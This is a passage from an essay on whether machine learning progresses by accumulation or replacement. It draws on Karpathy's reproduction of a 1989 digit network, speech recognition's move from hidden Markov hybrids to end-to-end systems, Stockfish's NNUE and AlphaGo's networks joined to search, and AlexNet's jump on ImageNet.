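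After the first change, the network classified every training image correctly but did no better on new ones. It was memorising the training images, and most of the later gains came from techniques that discourage this. ReLU made little difference on its own in such a small network. Karpathy also tried a miniature transformer, which did not perform as well as the old convolutional design. By the end, the network misread 32 digits instead of 82, about 60% fewer, although training took almost four times as long.

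More data helped too. With 50,000 training images instead of 7,291, and none of the modern techniques, the error fell to 2.74%. With both, it fell to 1.25%. In this experiment, three decades of small repairs reduced the error more than a sevenfold increase in data did. This is evidence against the idea that only data and compute matter, though real data sets grew by far more than seven times. Karpathy estimated that the largest collections had grown roughly a hundred million times in raw pixels since 1989. He also thought further progress would soon have required a bigger computer.

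Karpathy's main conclusion was that little had changed "on the macro level" in 33 years. Researchers still stacked layers of neurons and adjusted the weights by backpropagation, and he found the 1989 paper easy to follow. This is good evidence of continuity in one line of research, but he picked a paper whose approach eventually became standard. A modern reader would find much less to reuse in a 1989 paper on expert systems, so the experiment can't show how much of the field as a whole survived.

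Karpathy also noticed that practitioners had moved from training a network for each task to adapting a pretrained one. This changed their work a great deal, though the underlying techniques had stayed much the same.

### Ideas that wait for machines

The accumulation view has to explain why good ideas can lie unused for decades. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea may succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best, and that an idea that doesn't suit them may look like a failure when it is only early. One of Hooker's examples is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a programmable computer that Babbage never built, partly because he had difficulty making parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered its principles about a century later.

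Hooker's main example is neural networks. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which involves many small steps that a machine can carry out at the same time. An ordinary processor handles many kinds of task but can run only a few of these steps at once, while a graphics chip (GPU) can run very many. Hooker compares a well-known Google experiment of 2012, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, with a paper from the following year in which two processor cores and four GPUs did the same job.

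Hooker thinks software also helped rule-based AI stay popular for so long. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

The hardware lottery explains why an idea might be delayed, but not exactly how long neural networks were delayed. According to *How neural networks work*, an explainer from Ars Technica, computers more powerful than AlexNet's two consumer GPUs existed five or even ten years earlier, and researchers had used graphics chips to speed up neural networks since at least 2004. A well-funded group could also have collected a million images from the web by then. Hooker could answer that cheap hardware with convenient software lets many people try an idea, while a supercomputer does not. Still, a well-funded laboratory could have tried sooner, and none did, most likely because few people expected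 it to work. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalled that before it "people did not believe in data". Kuhn's idea of a paradigm includes such beliefs about what is worth trying, so accumulation alone can't explain the delay.

Hooker's argument also implies that the ideas that prevailed are not necessarily the best. She points to capsule networks, which were designed to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips tuned for the standard operations. If hardware favours methods that are already popular, machine learning may show continuity partly because other methods are harder to try.

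### Two readings of the Bitter Lesson

In a well-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research the most effective methods had been general ones that could use ever cheaper computation. He named two kinds, search and learning.

Sutton described a repeated pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps in the short run. Progress then levels off, and eventually a method that relies on more computation overtakes theirs. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, the same happened in Go, with programs that combined search and learning from self-play. Sutton also saw the pattern in speech recognition,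 where statistical models prevailed, and in vision, where researchers moved away from hand-designed features.

Supporters of accumulation can read this history as continuous, because researchers have used search and learning throughout, on a larger scale with each generation. Sutton himself called deep learning in speech recognition the latest step in a "consistent direction".

People who think new approaches replace old ones can quote the same essay. Sutton wrote of the older vision methods that "today all this is discarded", and he called the effort to build human knowledge into speech systems a colossal waste of researchers' time. Search and learning survived, but that would have been little consolation to researchers who had spent their careers on the older methods.

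Both readings are fair, because Sutton's claim covers two classes of method and only one of them gets replaced. It is hard to tell beforehand which class a method belongs to. Hidden Markov models counted as the general, computation-heavy option when they beat the linguists' systems, but they later lost to deep networks, which had even less built-in knowledge. Deep networks for vision also contain some human knowledge, since convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

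The same difficulty arises with large language models. Karpathy (2025) reported in *Animals vs Ghosts* that Sutton's essay had become almost a biblical text among the people who build them. They assume that language models fit its advice because the models keep improving with more compute. Sutton disagrees. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he rejected the idea that imitating human text gives a model a good starting point for learning from experience, and he has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Since Sutton and the essay's keenest readers disagree about whether language models fit its lesson, the essay is not much of a guide to which current methods will last.

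### A family tree of methods

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposed a way to express continuity as a matter of degree. He was answering people who say that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities), needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away, and he asked how new that paradigm would have to be.

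He arranged the history as an evolutionary tree, with branch points at these dates:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: networks with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and large language models
- 2022: RLHF and chatbots
- 2024: models that reason step by step before answering

Today's chatbots share a very recent ancestor, while a chatbot and an image-recognition network from the 1990s share only a distant one. The question is then which ancestor AGI will share with language models. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Yann LeCun expects it to branch off after deep learning but before language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. So even these prominent critics of language models expect AGI to build on much of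 the same technology.

The tree is an improvement on asking whether a change was a revolution. But a method can have parents on different branches, which species seldom do. RLHF combined language models with reinforcement learning, which had developed separately for decades, and the system Marcus expects would also have at least two parents. Dating the last common ancestor is of little use for such a hybrid, because the date doesn't show how much came from each side. The tree also doesn't measure how much work a new branch takes. Two systems could share an ancestor from 2017 and still need quite different data, chips and skills.

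### What a common ancestor proves

Almost any invention builds on earlier ones. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* made this point about AlexNet, citing Brian Arthur's theory that every new technology is a combination of older ones. The reader concluded that the sceptics had been right about the separate components, which did not work until somebody combined them. If Arthur's theory is correct, we can't tell whether a new system replaced its rivals by finding old parts in it. Google's neural translation system also built on work from the 1980s, and it still replaced the phrase tables.

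AlexNet (2012) descended from LeCun's networks, not from the hand-designed features and classifiers that it beat. It therefore continued the work of the few researchers who had stuck with neural networks, but not the work of most vision researchers. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton stress how little was new in AlexNet, yet Bengio and colleagues also write that the vision community "rapidly abandoned" its earlier approaches.

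A shared ancestor also does not show that working knowledge passed from one generation to the next. Malik recalls a joke from the years when neural networks were out of favor that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at the field's main conference. He names only four "true believers" who persisted: Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The published ideas would have survived without them, but much of the skill of training such networks might have been lost.

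Those who argue for accumulation can best reply by conceding that precursors are easy to find and counting only old parts that still do their original job. Backpropagation qualifies because it trains language models as it trained LeCun's digit reader. Karpathy's experiment is stronger evidence than any list of precursors for the same reason, since he ran the old system and improved it by adding new parts.

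Some of the displaced community's knowledge also carried over. Malik points out that Ross Girshick and colleagues soon adapted AlexNet to find objects within a picture by using region proposals, a computer vision technique for picking out the parts of an image worth examining. Vision researchers also kept their data sets and their ways of testing. By Malik's account, both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to check AlexNet's result, and the evidence was clear within a year or two. They could hardly have checked the result so quickly if their training had become worthless.

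The view also leads to testable predictions. Morris expects the next breakthrough to revive a known idea and draw on a new source of data, perhaps video or robots. Karpathy, assuming that the lessons of his experiment continue to hold, imagined that the neural networks of 2055 would be basically the same as those of 2022, only far larger. A leading system that learned without anything like backpropagation would count heavily against Karpathy's forecast, even if it built on many earlier ideas.

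## The case that old methods are replaced one part at a time

The number of old parts still doing their original job depends on the year examined. The speech recognisers of 2012 had one new part in an otherwise old design, so they could be taken as an example of new methods adding to old ones. By 2019, Google was selling phones whose speech recogniser had lost most of that design.

On this third account of how the field changes, a new method first enters an existing system as one component, and the old system supplies everything else the method needs. If the method does well there, engineers extend it to neighbouring components, until little of the old system remains. Engineers see each step as an addition to the old system, although the steps together can replace it.

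The replacement of old parts was nearly complete in speech recognition, but in chess and Go it stopped partway, leaving hybrids of old and new methods that have lasted for years.

### The classical speech recogniser

A speech recogniser looks for the most probable sequence of words W, given a recording X. The classical statistical design splits this problem in two and searches for the W with the highest value of

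P(X | W) × P(W)

IBM's translation formula has the same form. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, describe the components that supply the two probabilities:

- Feature extraction cuts the recording into short frames and turns each one into a list of numbers that describe its sound.
- The acoustic model estimates how well each frame fits each possible speech sound. For decades it was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical measurements of a sound by adding up bell-shaped curves.
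- The hidden Markov model puts the sounds in order. It can stay in one of its states for several frames, which allows for fast and slow speakers.
- The pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds in each word. "Knife", for example, is n, ay, f.
- The language model supplies P(W), traditionally from counts of how often each word follows the few words before it.

A procedure called beam search combines the scores and keeps only the most promising partial transcripts. Specialists built most of these parts separately, and each part had its own training procedure.

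### A neural network in one slot

Around 2010, research groups began replacing the Gaussian mixtures with deep neural networks while keeping the other parts. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported results from four groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

The network took in several neighbouring frames and estimated the probability of each state of the hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model needed the reverse, the probability of the frame given the state, but Bayes' rule provides it up to a constant:

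P(frame | state) ∝ P(state | frame) / P(state)

To replace the Gaussian mixture with the network, engineers only had to divide the network's output for each state by how common that state was.

The old system also supplied the labels used to train its successor. The network needed a correct state for every frame, and labeling hundreds of hours of speech by hand was impractical, so the researchers used the existing Gaussian system to match the frames to the transcripts. In Microsoft's experiments on voice search, a more accurate Gaussian system produced better labels, which led to a better network.

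Researchers had tried much the same thing about twenty years earlier, using networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The gains were too small for these networks to replace the Gaussian mixtures. Results on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, help explain why. All the systems below were trained on about 300 hours of it and tested on the same recordings.

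| System | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures with a hidden Markov model | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer in place of the mixtures | 26.0% |
| The same, with neighbouring frames as extra input | 22.4% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 17.1% |
| The same, after further refinements (2012) | 16.1% |
| Best hybrid in Prabhavalkar and colleagues' 2023 survey | 6.6% |
| Best end-to-end system in the same survey | 5.4% |

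The shallow network was worse than the mixtures until it was given neighbouring frames as input, and even then it was only slightly better. The deep network beat a Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours of speech. Gains elsewhere were often smaller. The error rate on broadcast news fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%. On Google's voice input it fell by about 23%, to 12.3%. Combining the network with the old Gaussian system lowered it further, to 11.8%, so the old method was still useful at that point.

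The table shows that hybrid systems can still improve substantially before they are replaced. Errors fell from 16.1% to 6.6% in systems that kept the hidden Markov model, and fell only another 1.2 points when it was removed. The later systems also had better training methods and language models, so the table can't show how much any single part contributed.

### From one part to the whole

The neural acoustic model soon made some other parts of the speech recognition system less useful. Hinton and colleagues noted that standard techniques for adjusting the input features helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because deep networks learned suitable features themselves. Neural networks also replaced word counts in the language model, but the overall architecture stayed the same. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) treats the neural acoustic model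 and the later move to a single network as two separate breakthroughs.

That single network, called an end-to-end system, turns sound directly into letters or word fragments. Training adjusts the whole network at once to make the correct transcript more probable. The main difficulty is that a recording has many more frames than its transcript has letters, and nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter.

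One solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds a blank symbol to the alphabet. The network outputs a letter or a blank for every frame, and the system then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. For ten frames, the output "s – – e e – e e – –" becomes "see". Many other outputs also reduce to "see", so training raises the sum of their probabilities. Later designs based each prediction on the letters already written, or used attention to select the relevant part of the recording. None of these methods needs a pronunciation dictionary.

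Alex Graves and colleagues proposed CTC in 2006, before deep networks had displaced the Gaussian mixtures. The idea of replacing the whole system was therefore available early, but replacing one part worked first. As late as 2017, the thesis *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* described end-to-end systems as generally less accurate than the best hybrids.

In 2019 Google launched its first end-to-end recogniser for live speech, on the Pixel 4 phone. Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that the 2021 version for the Pixel 6 was significantly better than Google's 80-gigabyte cloud model. Other companies moved more slowly, partly because a commercial recogniser has to respond while the user is still talking and adapt to new vocabulary. In 2023 end-to-end systems were more dominant in academic research than in commercial products.

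Some of the old design survived. End-to-end recognisers still use beam search, although in a much simpler form, and many add a separate language model. The usual method scores each candidate transcript W by

log P(W | X) + γ log P(W)

where γ sets the language model's influence. This looks redundant, because the main network has already learned something about which words go together. But it learned that from transcribed speech, whereas a language model can learn from any text, and text is much easier to collect. An engineer can also swap in a language model for a new subject without retraining the recogniser.

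End-to-end speech recognition systems replaced the Gaussian mixtures, the pronunciation dictionary and the hidden Markov model, at least where transcribed speech is plentiful. People who wrote pronunciation dictionaries lost most of their role, but people who worked on search or language models kept much of theirs. Part of the hidden Markov model approach survives in CTC and related methods, which also sum over the possible ways of lining up sounds with symbols.

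### Chess: a new evaluation inside an old search

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. Stockfish, an open-source engine, looks ahead with alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative already examined. Until 2020 Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and tuned in test games.

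In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), that could do the evaluating instead, and left the search unchanged. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* credits the idea to programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine recalculates only part of the network and can run it on an ordinary processor. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network still roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second. Its better evaluations more than made up for the lost speed, and in 60,000 test games the network added about 93 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess. An advantage of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

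Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written formula in stages. At first the network was off by default. Later that month, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, they made a mixture the default, in which the network evaluated positions where the two sides had roughly equal material and the old formula evaluated the rest. That gained about 20 Elo points over using the network everywhere. In August 2023 they deleted the old formula, which was by then about 250 points weaker, according to Stockfish's documentation as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

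As in speech recognition, the old method supplied training data for the new one. The first networks learned from Stockfish's own evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from its rival Leela Chess Zero.

Stockfish thus dropped its mixture of hand-written and neural evaluation after three years, but it still combines a neural network with alpha-beta search. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reported that Stockfish won its twelfth consecutive season title at the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless 59–41 in the final.

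### Go: networks joined to tree search

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, too many for the kind of search that worked in chess. Programs used Monte Carlo tree search instead. It explores one line of play at a time, favouring moves that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried. At the end of each line, it estimates who is winning and updates the scores of the moves that led there. Early versions made that estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), these versions reached amateur level and then stalled.

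Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 (Google DeepMind, 2026), added neural networks to this search. A policy network suggested moves to explore, and a value network estimated who was winning. The search checked the networks' initial estimates by looking ahead, because a move that looks good at first may have a strong reply.

A year later, AlphaGo Zero changed nearly everything except the search. It used one network for both tasks and learned without human games or hand-designed features. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) puts the gain from merging the two networks at about 600 Elo points, and the gain from a better network design at about another 600. AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the version that played Lee used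 48.

AlphaGo Zero also tied the network and the search together during training. The program played against itself, and training reduced this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. For each possible move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave it before searching, and π(a) is the share of the search devoted to it. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that the network learns to imitate the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi and beat the leading engines of 2017, including a version of Stockfish that still used its hand-written formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than those engines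 but chose them more selectively.

Leading Go programs still follow this design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo, a strong open-source program, has an Elo rating of about 2,738 without search, similar to that of a weak professional. With 512 simulated lines per move, its rating rises to about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human's. Each doubling of the number of lines adds roughly the same number of points.

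Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go network without any search. After five months on seven graphics chips, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's, so tree search is not indispensable for training. But AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo's level within two days, so the result gives little reason to stop using search during play.

### What makes a hybrid last

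An obvious explanation is that engineers remove an old part once a network can learn its job from data. The pronunciation dictionary in speech recognition fits this explanation. A network with enough transcribed speech learns how spelling relates to sound, and the dictionary may even do harm by listing pronunciations that people don't use. The dictionary still helps when there is little speech to learn from.

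Chess shows that a network can learn part of a job. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish to score about 15 billion moves and trained a transformer to predict the scores. Without looking further ahead, the transformer played fast games against humans at grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, however, it rated 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data rated 2,711. The same tournament included two other networks with and without search:

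| Network | Choosing the move it finds most promising | Evaluating the position after each legal move | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Better networks have since narrowed the gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer suited to the geometry of the chessboard that reached a rating of 2,466 without tree search. AlphaZero had about the same rating with search, although the figures come from different tournaments. But the same network added over 100 points to Leela's rating when Leela used it with search. Each improvement in the network also improves the engine that searches, which makes it harder for a searchless program to catch up.

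The search may survive because it relies on exact computation. The rules of chess determine which position follows each move. But the hidden Markov model relied on the assumptions that each state of speech depends only on the one before it and that successive frames are independent. The first assumption describes speech poorly, and the second is plainly false. Stockfish's old formula was exact in that it gave the same answer every time, but it calculated a set of human rules of thumb. An old part seems least likely to be replaced when it computes something true. Proof checkers joined to large language models are another example.

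Beam search in speech recognition has also survived, although it is only approximate, so exactness can't fully explain why some old methods last. Like tree search, beam search does extra work on each particular case. A trained network has to store general patterns in a fixed number of weights, while a search can examine the specific sentence or game position. That advantage shrinks as networks improve, but it won't necessarily disappear.

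Joint training is the remaining candidate for explaining which parts last. In a classical recogniser each part has its own training target, and a part can get better at its target without making the transcripts more accurate. An end-to-end system avoids this by training its parts together. Yet Prabhavalkar and colleagues doubt that separate training hurt accuracy, since it made plain text easy to use. Chess engines don't seem to need a close fit between their parts either. Stockfish's networks now learn from positions scored by Leela's networks, which Leela's developers built for a different kind of search. Joint training can make removing an old part more attractive, but it doesn't explain which parts last.

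Of the three conditions, the kind of computation best distinguishes these cases. Learnability also matters, because nobody can remove a part until the network can do its job, but learnability is a matter of degree and depends on the amount of data.

### What the view predicts

This account would fit any outcome if its supporters waited to see what happened before labelling a hybrid. They could call it a stage if the old part disappeared and an end point if the old part stayed. However, the conditions above imply some predictions that could turn out to be false.

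If new methods normally enter as components, successful hybrids should come before complete replacements. The record is mixed. Neural translation passed through a short hybrid stage, and vision researchers fed features from neural networks to older classifiers. But the statistical speech recogniser that won DARPA's 1987 contest was not a rule-based system with one new part, and IBM's statistical translator contained no hand-written grammar. Hybrids were probably easier to build from the later statistical systems because their parts could be replaced separately. A hidden Markov model needs only a probability from its acoustic model, which a neural network can provide, whereas a grammar has no obvious place for a probability. The view therefore applies only to systems with separable parts.

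Someone who holds this view should also be able to predict which part will go next. The 2017 speech thesis predicted that deep learning would replace the hidden Markov model next, partly because the model's assumptions are false. Hybrids were still more accurate at the time, so the prediction could easily have failed, but it came true in research systems within a few years. One correct prediction is limited evidence, but it is better than an explanation made up afterwards.

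The prediction for chess and Go is that search will last. An engine that chose each move in a single pass through a network would refute it by beating the best searching engines given the same time per move. In April 2026 the strongest engines were still far from doing without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, and both use it. Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that one of Leela's networks had learned to look ahead internally, so a network that won without a separate search might still be searching internally.

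## Whether 2012 was a break: AlexNet taken apart

Speech recognition took most of a decade to abandon its old design, and chess engines still use part of theirs, but computer vision changed much faster. In 2012 one convolutional network, AlexNet, beat every hand-designed system in the ImageNet contest, and two years later nearly all the entries were convolutional networks. This seems the strongest candidate for a clean break in recent machine learning, though how much of a break it was depends on whether we consider how well programs performed, the ideas behind them or researchers' daily work.

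### The contest

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. The organisers gave every team about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and withheld the labels of the test photographs. A program could name five categories for each test photograph. Its top-5 error was the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among the five, so random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

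The results up to 2014 are from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) and include only entries that used no outside photographs. The later results are from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Kind of system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
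| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features, support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

The Toronto team also submitted an entry trained on extra ImageNet photographs, which had an error of 15.3%. The 2012 runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. Luck can't explain the gap, because when Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test photographs many times, AlexNet's error stayed between 16.0% and 16.8% and Tokyo's between 25.7% and 26.7%. In an analysis by ImageNet, AlexNet also beat the runner-up on nearly all the categories, so a few easy ones did not decide the result.

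### How the older systems worked

The systems that AlexNet beat described a picture in stages, which *Compressed Fisher Vectors for Large-Scale Image Classification* sets out as the standard approach.

First, the program took many small patches from the picture and summarised each one with a hand-designed formula. The best known, SIFT, recorded how strong the edges were in each direction around a point. Others recorded colour or texture.

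Next came an encoding step, which turned all these patches into a single list of numbers. The simplest encoding compared each patch with a fixed set of typical patches and counted the matches. Xerox's winning system of 2011 used a richer one, the Fisher vector. It started from a Gaussian mixture fitted to patches from many pictures, and recorded how the patches in the new picture differed from it. In simplified form, each Gaussian k contributed

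average over patches x of γₖ(x) × (x − μₖ) / σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the Gaussian's centre and spread, and γₖ(x) is the probability that patch x belongs to it.

Finally, a linear support vector machine for each category multiplied every number in the list by a learned weight and added the results. The program returned the five categories with the highest totals as its answer.

According to the team descriptions that ImageNet published, the University of Oxford's 2012 entry used 1,024 Gaussians and produced about 135,000 numbers for each type of patch description. The team had to compress these numbers to handle so much training data.

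"Hand-designed" is therefore only partly right, since both the Gaussians and the final weights came from data. But the classifier's mistakes could not change the earlier stages. If SIFT discarded something that distinguished two breeds of dog, training the classifier could not recover it. AlexNet instead started from raw colour values, and backpropagation adjusted every layer to reduce the final error.

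### How large the jump was

One way to measure a jump is by how long progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce it. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of a survey of sudden technical advances by the research group AI Impacts, applies this measure to AlexNet's result in the ImageNet contest.

From 2010 to 2011 the best error fell by 2.4 percentage points. From 2011 to 2012 it fell by 9.4 points, or 3.9 years' progress at the earlier rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet put the field 2.9 years ahead of the trend. In general,

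years ahead = (change from 2011 to 2012) / (change from 2010 to 2011) − 1

Percentage points may be the wrong unit, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error and the reciprocal of the error, both of which give more weight to improvements when the error is already low.

| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
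|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error | 0.330 | 2.222 | 5.7 |

These round to AI Impacts' figures of 3, 4 and 6 years, all below the ten years that the group treats as a large discontinuity. AlexNet's 15.3% entry would give about 3, 5 and 7 years, but it used extra data.

The weakness of the calculation, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that the earlier trend rests on just two points. If the winning team of 2010 had not entered, the first point would be the runner-up's 33.6% error, the earlier rate of progress would look three times as fast, and AlexNet would be only 0.2, 0.7 or 1.5 years ahead. A different choice of points has the opposite effect. Tokyo's 26.2% error in 2012 was slightly worse than the winning error of 2011, so a trend for hand-designed systems drawn through those two years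 would show no progress.

The organisers also changed the test, replacing 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. However, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also reports results on the original 2010 test, where the contest winner had an error of 28.2%, a Fisher vector system published in 2011 had 25.7% and AlexNet had 17.0%. The same formula then gives about 2.5, 3.5 and 5 years, so the changes to the categories made little difference.

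Hand-designed systems that competed after AlexNet provide another check. In ImageNet's published 2013 results, the best of these, from the National University of Singapore, had an error of 22.4%, an improvement of 5.8 points since 2010. At that rate, hand-designed systems would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% in about 2016, four years after AlexNet did. This estimate is rough, since most teams had stopped working on such systems by 2013, but it rests on a longer record.

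The rate of improvement after 2012 was a more important change. The winning error fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and nearly half in 2015. If progress had returned to 9% a year after AlexNet, the 2015 error would have been above 12% instead of 3.57%. Some of the faster progress came from extra effort. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined.

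AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a test of five people without special training, whose median error on the task was 19%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to do better. A person who had studied the categories made errors on 5.1% of the pictures, and networks passed that level in 2015. By 2017 the contest's classification task had become too easy to be useful, and the organisers retired it.

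In performance, 2012 was a break, but the jump was equal to a few years of progress rather than decades. It mattered mainly because it began a period of faster progress.

### Where AlexNet's parts came from

Most of AlexNet's parts were older than the contest.

| Part | Origin | What it did in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980); LeCun's digit reader (1989) | Let the network apply the same pattern detectors across the picture, with far fewer weights |
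| Backpropagation | 1970s; widely known from 1986 | Adjusted all 60 million weights |
| Data augmentation | In use by 2003 | Produced extra training pictures by shifting, mirroring and recolouring |
| GPU training | In use by 2004; Nvidia's CUDA software, announced in 2006, made it much easier | Cut training to five or six days on two graphics chips |
| ImageNet | Database 2009, contest 2010 | Supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs |
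| ReLU | Vinod Nair and Hinton (2010) | Made training several times faster |
| Dropout | Hinton's group (July 2012) | Reduced memorisation of the training pictures |

The most obvious difference between AlexNet and earlier networks was size. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, while a network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights.

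A network with 60 million weights can easily memorise its training pictures instead of learning anything general. Choosing one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels provided only about 12 million bits for setting those weights. Two of the parts in the table dealt with this problem.

Data augmentation was the older of AlexNet's two main methods for reducing overfitting. The team shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224 by 224 squares, sometimes mirrored. That multiplied the training set by 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048, although the copies were very similar. The team reported that without this it would have needed a much smaller network.

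Dropout was new. During training it switches off each unit in some layers with a probability of one half, choosing again for every picture, so that no unit can rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. After training, all the units stay on, but their outputs are halved. The effect resembles averaging the answers of a huge number of networks. Averaging several models was already an established technique, but it took too much computation when networks needed days to train.

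*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), published a few months before the contest results, reports the effect of dropout on ImageNet. The tests used an earlier version of the network and a stricter measure that allowed one guess instead of five. Without dropout, the network's error was 48.6%, worse than the 45.7% of the best Fisher vector system. With dropout in one layer, it fell to 42.4%. At that stage, the network beat the old approach only with dropout, a technique invented that year. The final AlexNet, which was larger, reached 37.5%.

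ReLU mostly made training faster. A small test network with ReLU units learned six times as fast as one with the older S-shaped function, and the team said they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Other novelties mattered less. Splitting a larger network across two chips lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and balancing the activity of neighbouring units lowered it by another 1.2. Overlapping the regions that the network summarises lowered it by 0.3. Without these three gains, AlexNet would still have led the Fisher vectors by about 6 points on the 2010 test.

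The dataset was the other recent part. Li's group first planned to have students label the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Paying people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, reduced this to two years. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton later called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

The accumulation view therefore describes the ideas well, although AlexNet needed some ideas published after 2009. The network also won without the pretraining on unlabelled data that Hinton's group had worked on.

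### Networks that had already won contests

A GPU-trained convolutional network had won image contests before AlexNet. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, describes DanNet, with which Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory won four contests. The datasets were smaller than ImageNet, and one contest, in 2011, was for reading handwritten Chinese characters.

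Schmidhuber has argued for this priority at length. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he credits GPU-trained convolutional networks with superhuman results in vision by 2011. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he describes the type of network behind many of the later wins as his laboratory's work, which built on research from the 1960s onwards.

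He is an interested party, but the AlexNet paper itself supports the dates. It cites Cireşan's team for data augmentation and compares the way it splits its network across two chips with their design. So if the first contest wins mark the break, it came in 2011. Dotan and Milli's explanation for the later date, that ImageNet's size impressed people, fits Hsu's account. It also fits the technical record, since a win on a small dataset didn't show whether such networks could handle 1,000 categories and more than a million photographs.

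### How the teams switched

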